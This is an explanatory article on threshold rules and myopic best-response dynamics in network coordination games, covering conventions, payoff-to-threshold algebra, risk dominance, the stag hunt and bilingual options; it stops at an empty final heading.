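# Best-response dynamics and threshold rules in network games: when a node switches to a new convention

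## Conventions as coordination games between neighbours

A network game is a model of people who each choose an action and whose payoffs depend on what the people around them choose. Best-response dynamics are one way to model how those choices change. From time to time, someone looks at what the others are doing and picks the action with the highest payoff given those choices. When the payoff comes from doing the same as one's neighbours, as with a file format or a way of greeting, people who behave this way follow a threshold rule, adopting a new practice only once a large enough share of their neighbours has adopted it. Economists and sociologists use such models to study how technologies, standards and customs spread, and why some stop partway.

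### Conventions and equilibria

In some places people shake hands when they meet, and in others they bow. Either greeting works if both people use it, and *Convention for One* (2026) gives greetings as the classic example of a convention. The philosopher David Lewis published the standard analysis of convention in 1969. He began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have wanted in the same way if nearly everyone had followed it instead. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows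 that everyone knows it, and so on (*Convention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

Economists usually use a simpler definition. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as "an equilibrium that everyone expects in interactions that have more than ...". An equilibrium is a pattern of actions in which nobody would gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a lone driver on the left would cause a collision, and driving on the left is an equilibrium for the same reason.

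Under either definition, a group can conform to a convention that is worse than an available alternative, and each member can still have good reasons to keep conforming. Different parts of a society can also follow different conventions. Young gives the example of the Australian railways, where New South Wales and Victoria long used different gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way.

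### The game on each link

Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains why the network matters using the choice of a word-processing program among people who send one another drafts. A writer cares much more about which program close colleagues use than about each program's share of the world market.

Each person is a node in a network, and a link joins two people who exchange drafts. A node's neighbours are the people it is linked to, and its degree, d, is the number of neighbours it has. Links run both ways, so neighbours' choices matter to each other. There are two actions. B is the old convention, the program everyone uses at first, and A is the new one. The two nodes on every link play the same game, which Easley and Kleinberg (2010) write with two positive numbers, a and b, in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*. The table gives the payoff to the node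 choosing the row.

| | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node uses A | a | 0 |
| Node uses B | 0 | b |

Here a is what a node gains on one link by matching a neighbour who uses A, compared with failing to match, and b is the same gain for B. Easley and Kleinberg set a = 3 and b = 2 in their running example, so the new program gives 1.5 times the payoff of the old one, but only between people who both have it.

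Two further assumptions turn this into a game on a network. The first is that a node uses one action for all its neighbours. Morris (2000) remarks in *Contagion* that the strategic problem becomes interesting only with this assumption. If a writer could freely use A with one colleague and B with another, every link would be a separate two-person game, and a switch on one link would not affect the others. Because the writer must choose one action for everybody, a colleague's switch can lead the writer to switch, which can then lead somebody who has never met that colleague to switch.

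The second assumption is that a node adds up its payoffs over all its links. Suppose a node has four neighbours, one on A and three on B. With a = 3 and b = 2, choosing A brings 3 and B brings 6, so B is better. If a second neighbour moves to A, the sums become 6 for A and 4 for B, so A is better.

The game covers only some of the reasons people copy one another. Easley and Kleinberg separate direct benefits, where a telephone or an e-mail account is worth more because one's friends have one, from informational effects, where other people's choices are evidence about quality. Iowa farmers who adopted hybrid seed corn after seeing how their neighbours fared with it are an example of informational effects. The payoff table above does not describe their decision, because the corn's yield did not depend on how many neighbours planted it. The table also leaves out cases where people coordinate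 by doing different things, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back.

The network is in equilibrium when every node's action is at least as good for it as the alternative, given what its neighbours do. Everyone using A and everyone using B are always equilibria. There may be others in which both conventions survive in different parts of the network, as the two rail gauges did. The usual exercise starts with everyone using B except a few early users of A, called seeds. Easley and Kleinberg suppose that the seeds switched for a reason outside the game, such as a belief that A is superior, and then ask how far A spreads.

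### The myopic best-response rule

To answer that, one needs a rule for the nodes that are not seeds. The standard choice is myopic best response. When a node gets the chance to revise, it does the following:

1. It looks at which action each neighbour is using now.
2. It adds up what A would pay against those actions, and then what B would pay.
3. It chooses the action with the larger sum.

The rule is called "myopic" because the node ignores what its neighbours will do next and how they will react to its own move. The node's total payoff from each action depends only on how many neighbours use each action, so the rule reduces to a threshold share of neighbours, q, determined by the payoffs a and b.

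To apply the rule, a node needs to know only its own two payoffs and its neighbours' present actions. It need not know its neighbours' payoffs or anything about the rest of the network, and the rule does not require the common knowledge in Lewis's definition. Weidenholzer explains the rule as a model of people who cannot forecast what others will do and so react to what they see. It still requires more knowledge than imitation, in which people copy whoever seems to be doing best without knowing what game they are playing.

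People also have little reason to look ahead when the stakes are small. Sending a draft in the wrong format wastes a few minutes. Working out how one's colleagues' colleagues will respond to a change of program would take longer and might well give the wrong answer.

Habit is another reason a node might treat its neighbours' actions as fixed. *Convention for One* argues that people keep to arbitrary routines even when they are alone, because a routine spares memory and attention, and because a learned skill takes effort to replace. One of its examples is a doctoral student who could write each project in either of two programming languages and stays with the one he tried first. If most people repeat yesterday's action on most days, yesterday's action predicts today's fairly well, and a node loses little by assuming its neighbours won't change. This defence works well for a settled population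 but is weaker once a new convention is spreading, because the neighbours' present actions then understate how many of them will soon be using A.

Bisin et al. (2006) saw "no valid reason" to tie local interaction to myopia, and built a model in which people respond to their neighbours' past actions and also anticipate their future ones. Easley and Kleinberg use the myopic rule throughout, but call models with longer-range reasoning an interesting research question.

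### Two nodes that could both do better

Two nodes share a single link and both use B, with a = 3 and b = 2, so each earns 2 per period. If either moves to A alone, its payoff drops to 0, so under the myopic rule neither ever switches, even though each would earn 3 per period if both used A.

Now let one of them look ahead. Say that it values a payoff one period from now at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same payoff today, a payoff two periods away at δ², and so on. If it stays on B for ever, its stream of payoffs is worth

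2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If it switches now, and the other node follows in the next period, the stream is worth

0 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3δ/(1 − δ).

Switching is better when 3δ > 2, that is, when the node values next period at more than two thirds of this one. At δ = 0.8, moving first yields 12 and staying on B yields 10. At δ = 0.5, the payoffs are 3 and 4, so the node stays on B. A node that counted only this period and the next would compare 3δ with 2 + 2δ and stay on B however patient it was.

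The calculation depends on the other node following, which requires no foresight from that node. Once its neighbour uses A, the node earns 3 by switching to A and 0 by staying on B, so it switches under the myopic rule, provided that the first node keeps using A until then.

When both nodes are forward-looking, the outcome can depend on whether they move at the same time. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, studied two players with identical payoffs who take turns to revise. They proved that, in every equilibrium, sufficiently patient players reach the better action within a finite number of periods and stay there. Patience does not guarantee this if the two always move at the same time. Each may then stay on the worse action for ever because it expects the other to, and neither can move first to show that it means to change. Calcagno, Kamada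 and colleagues (2013) similarly found that when two players revise at separate moments over a limited time, an outcome that is best for both is the only equilibrium outcome.

These results seriously challenge myopia in pairs, but they do not carry over easily to larger networks. Lagunoff and Matsui extend their theorem to any finite number of players, provided that all of them have the same payoffs. Two linked nodes meet that condition. Three nodes in a row do not, because the middle node earns payoffs from two links and the end nodes from one each. Switching first is also less attractive in a larger network. A node with four neighbours on B gives up 8 per period by switching alone. If each neighbour has four neighbours of its own and follows the myopic rule, it sees one user of A, expects 3 from A and 6 from B, and stays on B, so the first node could wait forever for the others to follow.

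### Where the model comes from

Threshold models of behaviour came before coordination games on networks. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling modelled residential segregation by assuming that each household stays in a neighbourhood or leaves depending on the mix of people living there, and that households tolerate different mixes. Simon Fraser University's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces how he extended this into a general account of choices that depend on how many others make them, chiefly in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*.

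In the same year, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which named the threshold and gave its most cited definition. A person's threshold is the proportion of a group that the person must see act before joining in, the point at which the perceived benefits of joining exceed the perceived costs. Granovetter's running example is riots, and he credited the idea to Schelling's segregation models. He started from the distribution of thresholds across the group and did not derive them from a payoff table. In his basic model there is no network, so everyone reacts to the whole crowd.

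Game theorists came to the subject in the 1990s through a different question, which was how to predict the equilibrium players will reach when a coordination game has several. The usual refinements cannot rule out any equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by deviating. Two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* addressed this by letting people adjust over time and occasionally make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) added continual random changes of action to a finite population that otherwise moves towards whichever action is doing better. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose their best reply to incomplete information about past play and sometimes err. Both papers found that, over a long time, rare mistakes select some equilibria over others.

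Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) places players on a circle, where each interacts with only a few neighbours. Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993) places them on a grid, where each chooses a best response at its own random times. Every player on the grid interacts directly with a few others and indirectly, through chains of neighbours, with everyone.

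Few offices or friendship networks look like circles or grids, and Morris doubted how much one could learn from results that depend on a particular geometry. In his 2000 paper, he instead considered any infinite network in which no node has more than some fixed number of neighbours, and asked for which values of q an action can spread from finitely many nodes to all the rest. Easley and Kleinberg later based their textbook account on his model, but used payoffs a and b in place of his single parameter q.

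## How the payoff matrix sets the threshold

The payoffs a and b and the single number q describe the same choice, and a few lines of algebra lead from one to the other. Take a node with d neighbours, and let p be the share of them using A. Then pd neighbours use A and (1 − p)d use B. Choosing A earns the node a on each link to an A-user and nothing on the rest, which comes to pda. Choosing B earns it (1 − p)db. A therefore pays at least as much as B when

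pda ≥ (1 − p)db.

Both sides contain d, and dividing by it leaves

pa ≥ (1 − p)b = b − pb.

Adding pb to both sides gives

p(a + b) ≥ b,

and, since a + b is positive, dividing by it gives

p ≥ b/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the threshold, q = b/(a + b). The node does better with A above that share and with B below it. At exactly q, both actions give the same payoff, and a tie-breaking rule determines the choice.

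With a = 3 and b = 2, the threshold is 2/5, so a node with four neighbours stays on B when one of them uses A (a share of 1/4) and switches when two do (1/2). If a rises to 4 while b stays at 2, the threshold falls to 2/6, or 1/3. Easley and Kleinberg show the effect of this change in an example network of 17 nodes, where a node at a tie chooses A. When two seeds start using A, the new convention stops after reaching seven nodes at a = 3 but reaches all 17 at a = 4.

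Only the ratio of the two payoffs affects q, because b/(a + b) = 1/(1 + a/b). *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) uses this to set the old convention's payoff to 1 and the new one's to 1 + α, where α is the new convention's relative advantage. The threshold is then 1/(2 + α). In the paper's example, a node with five neighbours, two of whom use the new convention, switches if 2(1 + α) ≥ 3, or α ≥ 1/2. When α = 1/2, the payoffs have the same ratio as a = 3 and b = 2, so the threshold is exactly two neighbours out of five.

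For a node's threshold to be q, the payoffs must satisfy a/b = (1 − q)/q. If the new convention A has the same payoff as B, a node needs half its neighbours to use A before it switches. A threshold of a quarter requires A's payoff to be three times B's, and a threshold of a tenth requires it to be nine times B's.

### Any coordination game with two actions

The zeros in the basic payoff table are a simplification. Two writers who use different programs can often still exchange drafts, but with damaged formatting, and the damage may be worse in one direction than in the other. Morris covers all such cases with one formula. He numbers the actions 0 and 1 and writes u(x, y) for a player's payoff on one link from choosing x when the neighbour chooses y. Here, 1 is the new convention and 0 is the old one.

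| | Neighbour chooses 1 | Neighbour chooses 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node chooses 1 | u(1,1) | u(1,0) |
| Node chooses 0 | u(0,1) | u(0,0) |

This is a coordination game if a node gets a strictly higher payoff from matching its neighbour's convention than from not matching it. That requires u(1,1) > u(0,1) when the neighbour uses the new convention and u(0,0) > u(1,0) when the neighbour uses the old one.

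If a share p of neighbours choose 1, the new convention earns p·u(1,1) + (1 − p)·u(1,0) per link on average, and the old one earns p·u(0,1) + (1 − p)·u(0,0). Putting the terms with p on one side and those with 1 − p on the other, the new convention pays at least as much when

p[u(1,1) − u(0,1)] ≥ (1 − p)[u(0,0) − u(1,0)].

This is the earlier inequality with a bracket where a stood and another where b stood. The same steps lead to

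q = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / ([u(0,0) − u(1,0)] + [u(1,1) − u(0,1)]).

In general, a is the gain from matching a neighbour on the new convention, u(1,1) − u(0,1), and b is the gain from matching a neighbour on the old one, u(0,0) − u(1,0). When a mismatch has a payoff of zero, a and b equal the matching payoffs u(1,1) and u(0,0).

Morris states the rule in terms of probability, so that the new action is a best response if the player thinks the other player will choose it with probability at least q. This is equivalent to a threshold on the share of neighbours, because a node that adds up its payoffs over ten neighbours, four of them using A, ranks the two actions as it would if it faced one player with a 40% chance of using A.

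### Which changes to the payoffs move the threshold

Many different matrices share a threshold because q depends only on the two gains. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number multiplies both gains by that number, which then cancels, so q is the same whether payoffs are in cents or dollars.

Adding a constant to both of a node's payoffs against the same neighbour action also leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose colleagues who use the new program, A, finish their drafts a day sooner, which is worth 5 to anyone who works with them. In the game with a = 3 and b = 2, the payoffs against an A-user rise from 3 and 0 to 8 and 5, and the gain from matching is still 3. The node benefits from having neighbours on A, but it gets the 5 whichever program it uses, so it has no more reason to switch than before.

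Morris reduces every coordination game with two actions to one standard form. He subtracts u(0,1) from both payoffs against a neighbour choosing 1 and u(1,0) from both payoffs against a neighbour choosing 0, then divides everything by the sum of the two gains from matching. The resulting payoffs are 1 − q for matching on the new action, q for matching on the old one and 0 for a mismatch.

Adding a constant to one action's payoffs against both kinds of neighbour does change the threshold. Suppose the new program, A, is also more pleasant to work with, which adds 1 per link whatever the neighbour uses. A now yields 4 against an A-user and 1 against a B-user, while B still yields 0 and 2. The gain from matching an A-user rises from 3 to 4 and the gain from matching a B-user falls from 2 to 1, so the threshold drops from 2/5 to 1/5.

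Paying people to use A lowers their threshold and so can speed up adoption, but paying them the same amount for having neighbours who use A leaves the threshold unchanged, even though both payments make universal adoption of A more attractive.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The stag hunt is the standard example of a game in which the best convention for everyone is also a dangerous one to try alone. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and neither can catch one without the other. Either can catch a hare alone. Let stag be the new convention and hare the old one, with these payoffs:

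| | Neighbour hunts stag | Neighbour hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Node hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

The gain from matching a stag hunter is 4 − 3 = 1, and the gain from matching a hare hunter is 3 − 0 = 3. The threshold for stag is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. A node with four neighbours earns 12 from hare whatever they do, and it earns 4 from stag for each neighbour who also hunts stag. With two neighbours hunting stag, it would earn 8 from stag, so it prefers hare. With three it is indifferent, and with all four it prefers stag.

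Stag is the payoff-dominant action, because everyone earns 4 when all hunt stag and 3 when all hunt hare. Hare is the risk-dominant action, meaning the better reply to a neighbour equally likely to hunt either. Against such a neighbour, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2 on average.

An action is risk-dominant when its threshold is below 1/2. At p = 1/2, the new convention is strictly better exactly when a > b, which is also when its threshold, b/(a + b), is below 1/2. Morris notes that, in symmetric games with two actions, this meaning of risk dominance matches the one the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used in 1988. The thresholds of the two actions add up to 1, so unless both are 1/2, one action is risk-dominant and the other is not. If everybody hunted stag at first, hare would be the new convention and its threshold would be 1/4.

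In the basic game, where a mismatch pays nothing, payoff dominance and risk dominance cannot conflict, because both come down to whether a or b is larger. For them to conflict, mismatches must hurt one side more than the other. Suppose the new convention is payoff-dominant, so that u(1,1) > u(0,0). The old one is risk-dominant if u(0,0) − u(1,0) > u(1,1) − u(0,1), which rearranges to

u(0,1) − u(1,0) > u(1,1) − u(0,0).

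The left side is how much better off the user of the old convention is than the user of the new one when two people fail to match. The right side is how much everyone would gain if all switched. In the stag hunt these are 3 and 1. Software can have the same structure, as when an old program opens every file and a new one opens only its own. People who keep the old program then lose little when their colleagues switch, but the first people to switch lose a lot.

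Reducing the stag hunt to Morris's standard form preserves each node's choice in every situation but reverses the ranking of the two conventions. In the reduced game, matching on stag pays 1/4 and matching on hare pays 3/4, so everyone would rather hunt hare together. A threshold alone is therefore not enough to determine which convention is better for people. Easley and Kleinberg describe q > 1/2 as the case in which the new technology is worse. That is right for their table, where mismatches pay zero, but in the stag hunt the threshold is 3/4 and the new convention is better for everyone.

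Morris proved that an action with threshold q above 1/2 cannot spread from finitely many nodes to everyone on any network. If nodes occasionally make mistakes, the risk-dominant action, whose threshold is below 1/2, tends to prevail in the long run.

### When no threshold exists

The formula assumes that both gains are positive. If only one is negative, one action is better whatever the neighbours do. Suppose the more pleasant program in the earlier example is worth 3 extra per link instead of 1. Its payoff is 6 against an A-user and 3 against a B-user, while the old program's payoffs are 0 and 2. The gain from matching a B-user is now 2 − 3 = −1. A node with no neighbours on A should still switch to A, so everyone using B is no longer an equilibrium. By Young's and Lewis's definitions, B could not be a convention in this population, since people would abandon it without waiting for anybody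 else.

Here the formula gives q = −1/5, which can be read as a threshold that every node has already passed. But the formula fails when a + b is negative, because dividing by a + b in the last step of the derivation then reverses the inequality. For example, if a = 1 and b = −3, A is again better against both kinds of neighbour, but b/(a + b) is 3/2, as though a node needed more neighbours on A than it has in total.

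If both gains are negative, people want to differ from their neighbours, like drivers choosing the emptier of two roads. The threshold rule is then reversed. With a = −3 and b = −2, the formula gives 2/5, and a node chooses A when at most 2/5 of its neighbours do.

### A third option: using both conventions

People with friends on two messaging services often keep accounts on both, and people who live near a language border often speak both languages. Easley and Kleinberg add this possibility to the game as a third action, which they call bilingual. A bilingual node uses A with neighbours who have only A, and B with those who have only B. Two bilingual nodes use whichever pays more. The payoffs per link, when A is the better convention, are these:

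| | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B | Neighbour uses both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node uses A | a | 0 | a |
| Node uses B | 0 | b | b |
| Node uses both | a | b | a |

A node that uses both conventions has c subtracted once from its total payoff, for the effort of learning and maintaining both. Without that deduction, using both would never be worse than using one.

Consider a node with four neighbours, where a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2.5, and suppose first that none of the neighbours is bilingual.

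| Neighbours on A | Neighbours on B | A pays | B pays | Both pay | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5.5 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 | both |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7.5 | both |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8.5 | A |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 9.5 | A |

When a node can use both conventions, it has two cut-offs. It takes up A once its payoff from A-using neighbours exceeds the penalty for using a second convention, and one such neighbour is enough. It drops B once its payoff from the remaining B-using neighbours falls below that penalty, which happens when only one is left. In the game with two actions, a single cut-off determines both decisions.

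The simple rule of two cut-offs fails as soon as some neighbours are bilingual. If a node has two neighbours on A and two on B, its best choice is to use both, for a payoff of 7.5. If the two A-users are bilingual instead, A yields 6 and using both still yields 7.5, but B yields 8 because the node can use it with all four neighbours, so the node stays on B. Half of the neighbours can use A in both cases, but the best choice differs, so no single share of neighbours determines the decision. It depends on how many use only A, only B and both.

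### The line of nodes

The consequences are easiest to follow on an infinite line, where each node has one neighbour on either side. Easley and Kleinberg work through this case, scaling the payoffs so that b = 1. If a = 1.5, the new convention's payoff is 50% higher than the old one's.

If nodes can only choose A or B, the threshold is 1/2.5 = 2/5. A node at the border has an A-user on one side and a B-user on the other, so half its neighbors use A. This is above the threshold, so the node switches to A. The next node is then at the border and switches for the same reason, so A spreads down the whole line.

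With the bilingual option, the border node gets 1.5 from A, 1 from B, or 2.5 − c from using both, where c is the cost of using both. It therefore uses both if c < 1 and A if c > 1.

If c is above 1, the border node does better by switching directly to A than by using both conventions. The next node then faces the same choice, so A spreads just as it did without the option of using both.

If c is below 1, the border node becomes bilingual. The next node then has a bilingual neighbour on one side and a B-user on the other. Its payoff is 1.5 if it uses A, 2 if it uses B (which works with both neighbours), and 2.5 − c if it uses both. Using both is therefore better than using B alone only if c is below 0.5.

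When c is below 0.5, therefore, the bilingual option also spreads down the line from node to node. Behind this wave, a bilingual node eventually has an A-user on one side and a bilingual neighbour on the other. Its payoff is 3 from using only A and 3 − c from using both, so it drops B. A spreads a little way behind the bilingual option, and the old convention disappears.

When c is between 0.5 and 1, the process stops after one step. At c = 0.75, for instance, the border node earns 1.75 by using both, against 1.5 from A. Its neighbour on the B side earns 2 by staying on B and would earn only 1.75 by using both. The line settles with A-users on one side, B-users on the other and one bilingual node between them. No node can gain by changing alone, although if all used A, the bilingual node and the B-users would each earn 3, up from 1.75 and 2.

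A spreads if c is below 0.5 or above 1 and stalls in between, a pattern that no threshold on a single scale could produce. A stalls because the bilingual node takes on the cost c to keep B, so its neighbour loses nothing by staying on B. For other values of a, A stalls when c is between a − 1 and 1. This range shrinks as a increases and vanishes at a = 2, where A spreads whatever the value of c.

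Easley and Kleinberg describe this from the point of view of the firm that makes B. If using both products is very easy, customers adopt A alongside B and later find B useless. If using both is nearly impossible, customers at the boundary must choose, and they choose the better product, A. B has the best chance of surviving if it is somewhat compatible with A. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues developed the model behind this example in *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (2007). They found that in some cases an old technology survives only if the difficulty of using both falls in a narrow intermediate range. They also found cases where two existing technologies can keep out a newcomer by becoming partly compatible with each other, which they call a limited "strategic alliance". The model is very simple and leaves out price, marketing and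 much else that firms compete on, and it doesn't show that any actual product survived this way.

### The bilingual game on other networks

The range from 0.5 to 1 is specific to the line. Immorlica and colleagues found an exact condition for A to fail to spread to everyone on infinite networks in which every node has the same degree. Yu and Choi (2019) restate it in *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs*. The condition depends on what they call a blocking structure, which consists of a group of B-users and a group of bilingual nodes, either of which may be empty. Each bilingual node has enough neighbours in the B group to make keeping B worth the cost. Each node in the B group prefers B to both alternatives, even if everybody outside the structure uses A. No finite set of seeds can spread A to everyone if and only if removing a finite set of nodes always leaves a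 blocking structure in the rest of the network. On the line at c = 0.75, a bilingual node followed by an endless run of B-users is such a structure.

In the same setting, a node that has adopted A never drops it, and a node that has dropped B never readopts it. If b is larger than a, A can't spread to every node in any of these networks. Bilingual users therefore don't help a worse convention take over in this game, where a mismatch has a payoff of zero.

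The option of using both conventions can also help a better one spread. Suppose the network is a tree (a network with no loops) where each node has three neighbours, and keep a = 1.5 and b = 1. Without the bilingual option, a node with one neighbour on A and two on B would earn 1.5 from A and 2 from B, so A never spreads beyond the seeds. With the option, that node earns 3.5 − c by using both, so it becomes bilingual if c is below 1.5. The next node out has one bilingual neighbour and two on B, and it compares 3.5 − c from using both with 3 from B. If c is below 0.5, it becomes bilingual as well, the nodes behind it switch to A entirely, and A spreads through the tree. On the line, however, a moderately high c stops A where it would have spread without the bilingual option.

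Yu and Choi proved that if the new convention A can spread on a tree in this game at a given combination of payoffs and cost, it can also spread at that combination on every other infinite network whose nodes have the same degree as the tree's.

Extra links can also let A spread. A stalls on the line with c = 0.75, but it advances if each node is linked to the two nearest nodes on either side instead of one, and the cost is doubled to 1.5 to keep it the same per link. The first node beyond the A-users then has two neighbours on A and two on B. It earns 3 from A, 2 from B and 3.5 from using both, so it becomes bilingual. The second node has one neighbour on A, one bilingual and two on B. It earns 3 from either convention alone and 3.5 from both, so it becomes bilingual too. The first node now has only one neighbour who uses B alone. Keeping B would earn it 1 and cost 1.5, so it drops B. The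 third node is then in the position the second was in, and A advances indefinitely with a short bilingual zone ahead of it.

Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, proved that for any cost of using both conventions, there is some network in which a convention that is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant can spread to everyone. Immorlica and colleagues had shown that for any fixed degree, there are payoffs and costs at which the better convention does not spread in any network of that degree. The two results are consistent because the degree of Oyama and Takahashi's network can depend on the payoffs and the cost.

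### When the two kinds of dominance conflict

Oyama and Takahashi's main question is about games like the stag hunt, in which the new convention is payoff-dominant and the old one is risk-dominant. With only these two actions, the new convention cannot spread from finitely many nodes in any network, but in some networks the old one can spread to everyone from a few nodes among users of the new one.

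A bilingual option with a small payoff penalty can reverse this. In the stag hunt on the line, suppose a hunter can equip for both animals at a payoff penalty of c, earning 4 from a stag hunter and 3 from a hare hunter. The border node, with one neighbour of each kind, earns 4 from stag, 6 from hare and 7 − c from equipping for both. The next node, between a doubly equipped hunter and a hare hunter, has the same three payoffs. If c is below 1, both nodes equip for both animals. A node between a stag hunter and a doubly equipped hunter earns 8 from stag alone, so it gives up hare. Stag therefore spreads down the whole line although its threshold is 3/4.

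*Contagion and uninvadability in local interaction games* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2015) gives the final version of the theorem. When using both conventions reduces payoffs only slightly, the payoff-dominant convention can spread from a finite group to everyone in some network. When the reduction is large, the risk-dominant convention can spread this way. For some payoffs there is also a middle range of reductions in which each convention can spread, though in different networks. In that range the payoff-dominant convention needs a network more complicated than a line with the same pattern of links at every position. Oyama and Takahashi construct one from a chain of nodes and further nodes linked only to the chain.

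The cost at which the balance tips depends on something that q leaves out. Let m be the amount by which the payoff-dominant convention is better when everybody uses it, u(1,1) − u(0,0), and keep a and b for the two gains from matching. In these terms, the payoff-dominant convention can spread in some network, and no network lets the other convention displace it, if the cost per link is below

mb / [2(b + m − a)].

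For the stag hunt, with a = 1, b = 3 and m = 1, this is 3/6, or 0.5 per link. Each node on the line has two links, so this matches the limit of 1 per node found above.

One of Oyama and Takahashi's examples has u(1,1) = 11, u(1,0) = 0, u(0,1) = 3 and u(0,0) = 10. The gains are a = 8 and b = 10, so the threshold for the new convention is 5/9 without a bilingual option. With the option, the new convention is secure if being bilingual reduces a player's payoff by less than 5/3 per link, and the old one is secure if the reduction is more than 40/19, about 2.1. Between those values, each convention can spread in some network.

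Adding 1 to both payoffs against a neighbour on the new convention makes them 12 and 4. This leaves q at 5/9, but m doubles from 1 to 2, and the limit below which the new convention is secure rises from 5/3 to 5/2. At a cost of 2.2 per link, the change makes the new convention secure instead of the old one.

Adding a constant to one column of the payoff matrix can change a node's choice when some of its neighbours are bilingual. Against a neighbour who can use either convention, the new one gives u(1,1) and the old one gives u(0,0), so the node compares these two payoffs directly. In the game with two actions, they came from different kinds of neighbours and the node never compared them, so a constant added to one column did not affect its choice.

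## From a share to a number of neighbours: degree, costs and differences between nodes

A node with three neighbours can have one or two of them on A, but never the 1.2 that a threshold of 2/5 implies. It switches once the number of A-users among its neighbours reaches the smallest whole number that is at least qd. With a = 3 and b = 2, so that q = 2/5, nodes that choose A at a tie need these numbers:

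| Neighbours (d) | qd | A-users needed | Share of neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4 | 40% |

All ten nodes have the same payoffs, but the share of neighbours on A at which they switch ranges from 40% to 100%. In the table, only the nodes with five or ten neighbours can have exactly 2/5 of them on A, which is a tie. If these nodes kept B at a tie, they would need three and five A-users respectively to switch.

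Rounding qd up to a whole number adds less than one neighbour, and so less than 1/d to the required share. That is less than a third for someone with three close colleagues, and less than a hundredth for someone with a hundred contacts. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) reports simulations with an average of 100 neighbours per node, which is enough for small changes in the threshold to change the required number of neighbours.

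At low degrees, because of rounding, a large change in payoffs can leave the number of A-users a node needs unchanged. A node with four neighbours needs two A-users at any q above 1/4 and up to 1/2. If b is 2, that range corresponds to values of a from 2 to just under 6, so the new convention could become almost three times as valuable without any effect on this node. Over the same range, the number needed by a node with ten neighbours falls from five to three. When a rises from 3 to 4, as in Easley and Kleinberg's example, only the nodes in the table with three, six, eight or nine neighbours need fewer A-users than before.

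One neighbour using A is enough to switch any node with at most 1/q neighbours. When q = 2/5, these are the nodes with one or two neighbours. Thresholds can also differ between nodes, and *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) analyses how differences in degree and threshold combine in large networks.

### A benefit that does not depend on neighbours

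Some people simply like one program better than another. Young (2016), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, adds this to the game by giving each person a payoff from every link plus a personal payoff from the action itself. Let v be the amount by which a node prefers A to B before it considers its neighbours. If the node adds up its payoffs over its links and receives v once, A pays at least as much as B when

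pda + v ≥ (1 − p)db,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (b − v/d)/(a + b).

Multiplying by d turns this into a number of neighbours, qd − v/(a + b). The standing benefit therefore lowers every node's requirement by the same amount, whatever its degree. With a = 3, b = 2 and v = 5, that amount is one neighbour. A node with ten neighbours needs three A-users instead of four, and a node with five needs one instead of two.

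A node with one or two neighbours now adopts A even if none of them has, because v is greater than the most it could earn by matching neighbours on B. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, treat such nodes as seeds that arise within the model from people's preferences, so nobody has to pick the early adopters. These seeds also have no reason to return to B, whereas a seed that somebody else picked may drop A the first time it can revise its choice.

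Other models average payoffs over neighbours. The condition is then pa + v ≥ (1 − p)b, and the threshold is

(b − v)/(a + b),

which is the same at every degree. With v = 1 it is 1/5, the figure from the earlier example of a program that is worth 1 extra on every link. If payoffs add up and the node receives the 1 only once, a node with five neighbours has a threshold of 0.36 and still needs two A-users.

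Adding and averaging lead to the same threshold if there is no standing benefit, because d cancels. When there is one, the choice depends on what the links represent. Adding suits a writer who exchanges drafts with every colleague every week, since having more colleagues means having more to lose from a mismatch. Averaging suits someone who spreads a fixed number of meetings over all their contacts.

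A standing benefit can also help a convention that is worse for everybody. In one of Young's examples, A is an easy-to-use computer, worth 8 to its owner whatever other people have. B is better for exchanging work, so each link gives both people 4 if they both use B and 1 if they both use A. If everybody has four neighbours, each person gets 16 when all use B and 12 when all use A. Without the standing benefit, a B-user would switch only if all four neighbours used A. With it, the threshold is (16 − 8)/5 = 1.6, so two neighbours using A are enough to make them switch.

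### When only the new convention pays

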